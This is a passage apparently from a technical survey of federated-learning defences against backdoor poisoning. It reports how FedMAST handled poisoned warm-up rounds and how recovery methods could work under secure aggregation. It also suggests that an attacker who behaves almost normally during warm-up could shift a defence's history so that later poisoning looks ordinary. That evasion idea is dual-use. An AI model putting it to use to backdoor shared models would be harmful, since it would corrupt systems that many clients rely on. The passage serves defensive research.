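A history can also contain poison from before the defence started. FedMAST's main tests avoided this by starting with statistics from 50 rounds without an attack. When the attack began in round 1, without this history, FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in both warm-up rounds, and backdoor accuracy reached about 20%. It then rejected all 98 malicious updates that followed. The recovery was quick, but FedMAST detects this attack easily. An attacker who behaved almost normally during the warm-up might shift the history enough to make later poisoning look ordinary.

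Secure aggregation rules out most of these methods in their present form. FedRecover, Crab and FedMAST all need access to individual updates, and so does the repair step in *Never Too Late*. The first two steps of that method need only the saved global models, a captured trigger input and a record of who took part in each round, all of which a server can have under ordinary secure aggregation. An operator could therefore still look for the attack rounds and the likely attackers, then go back to a model from before the first suspicious round and retrain without those clients. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this combination, and the retraining would take more resources than their repair, but it would keep the clients' updates private.
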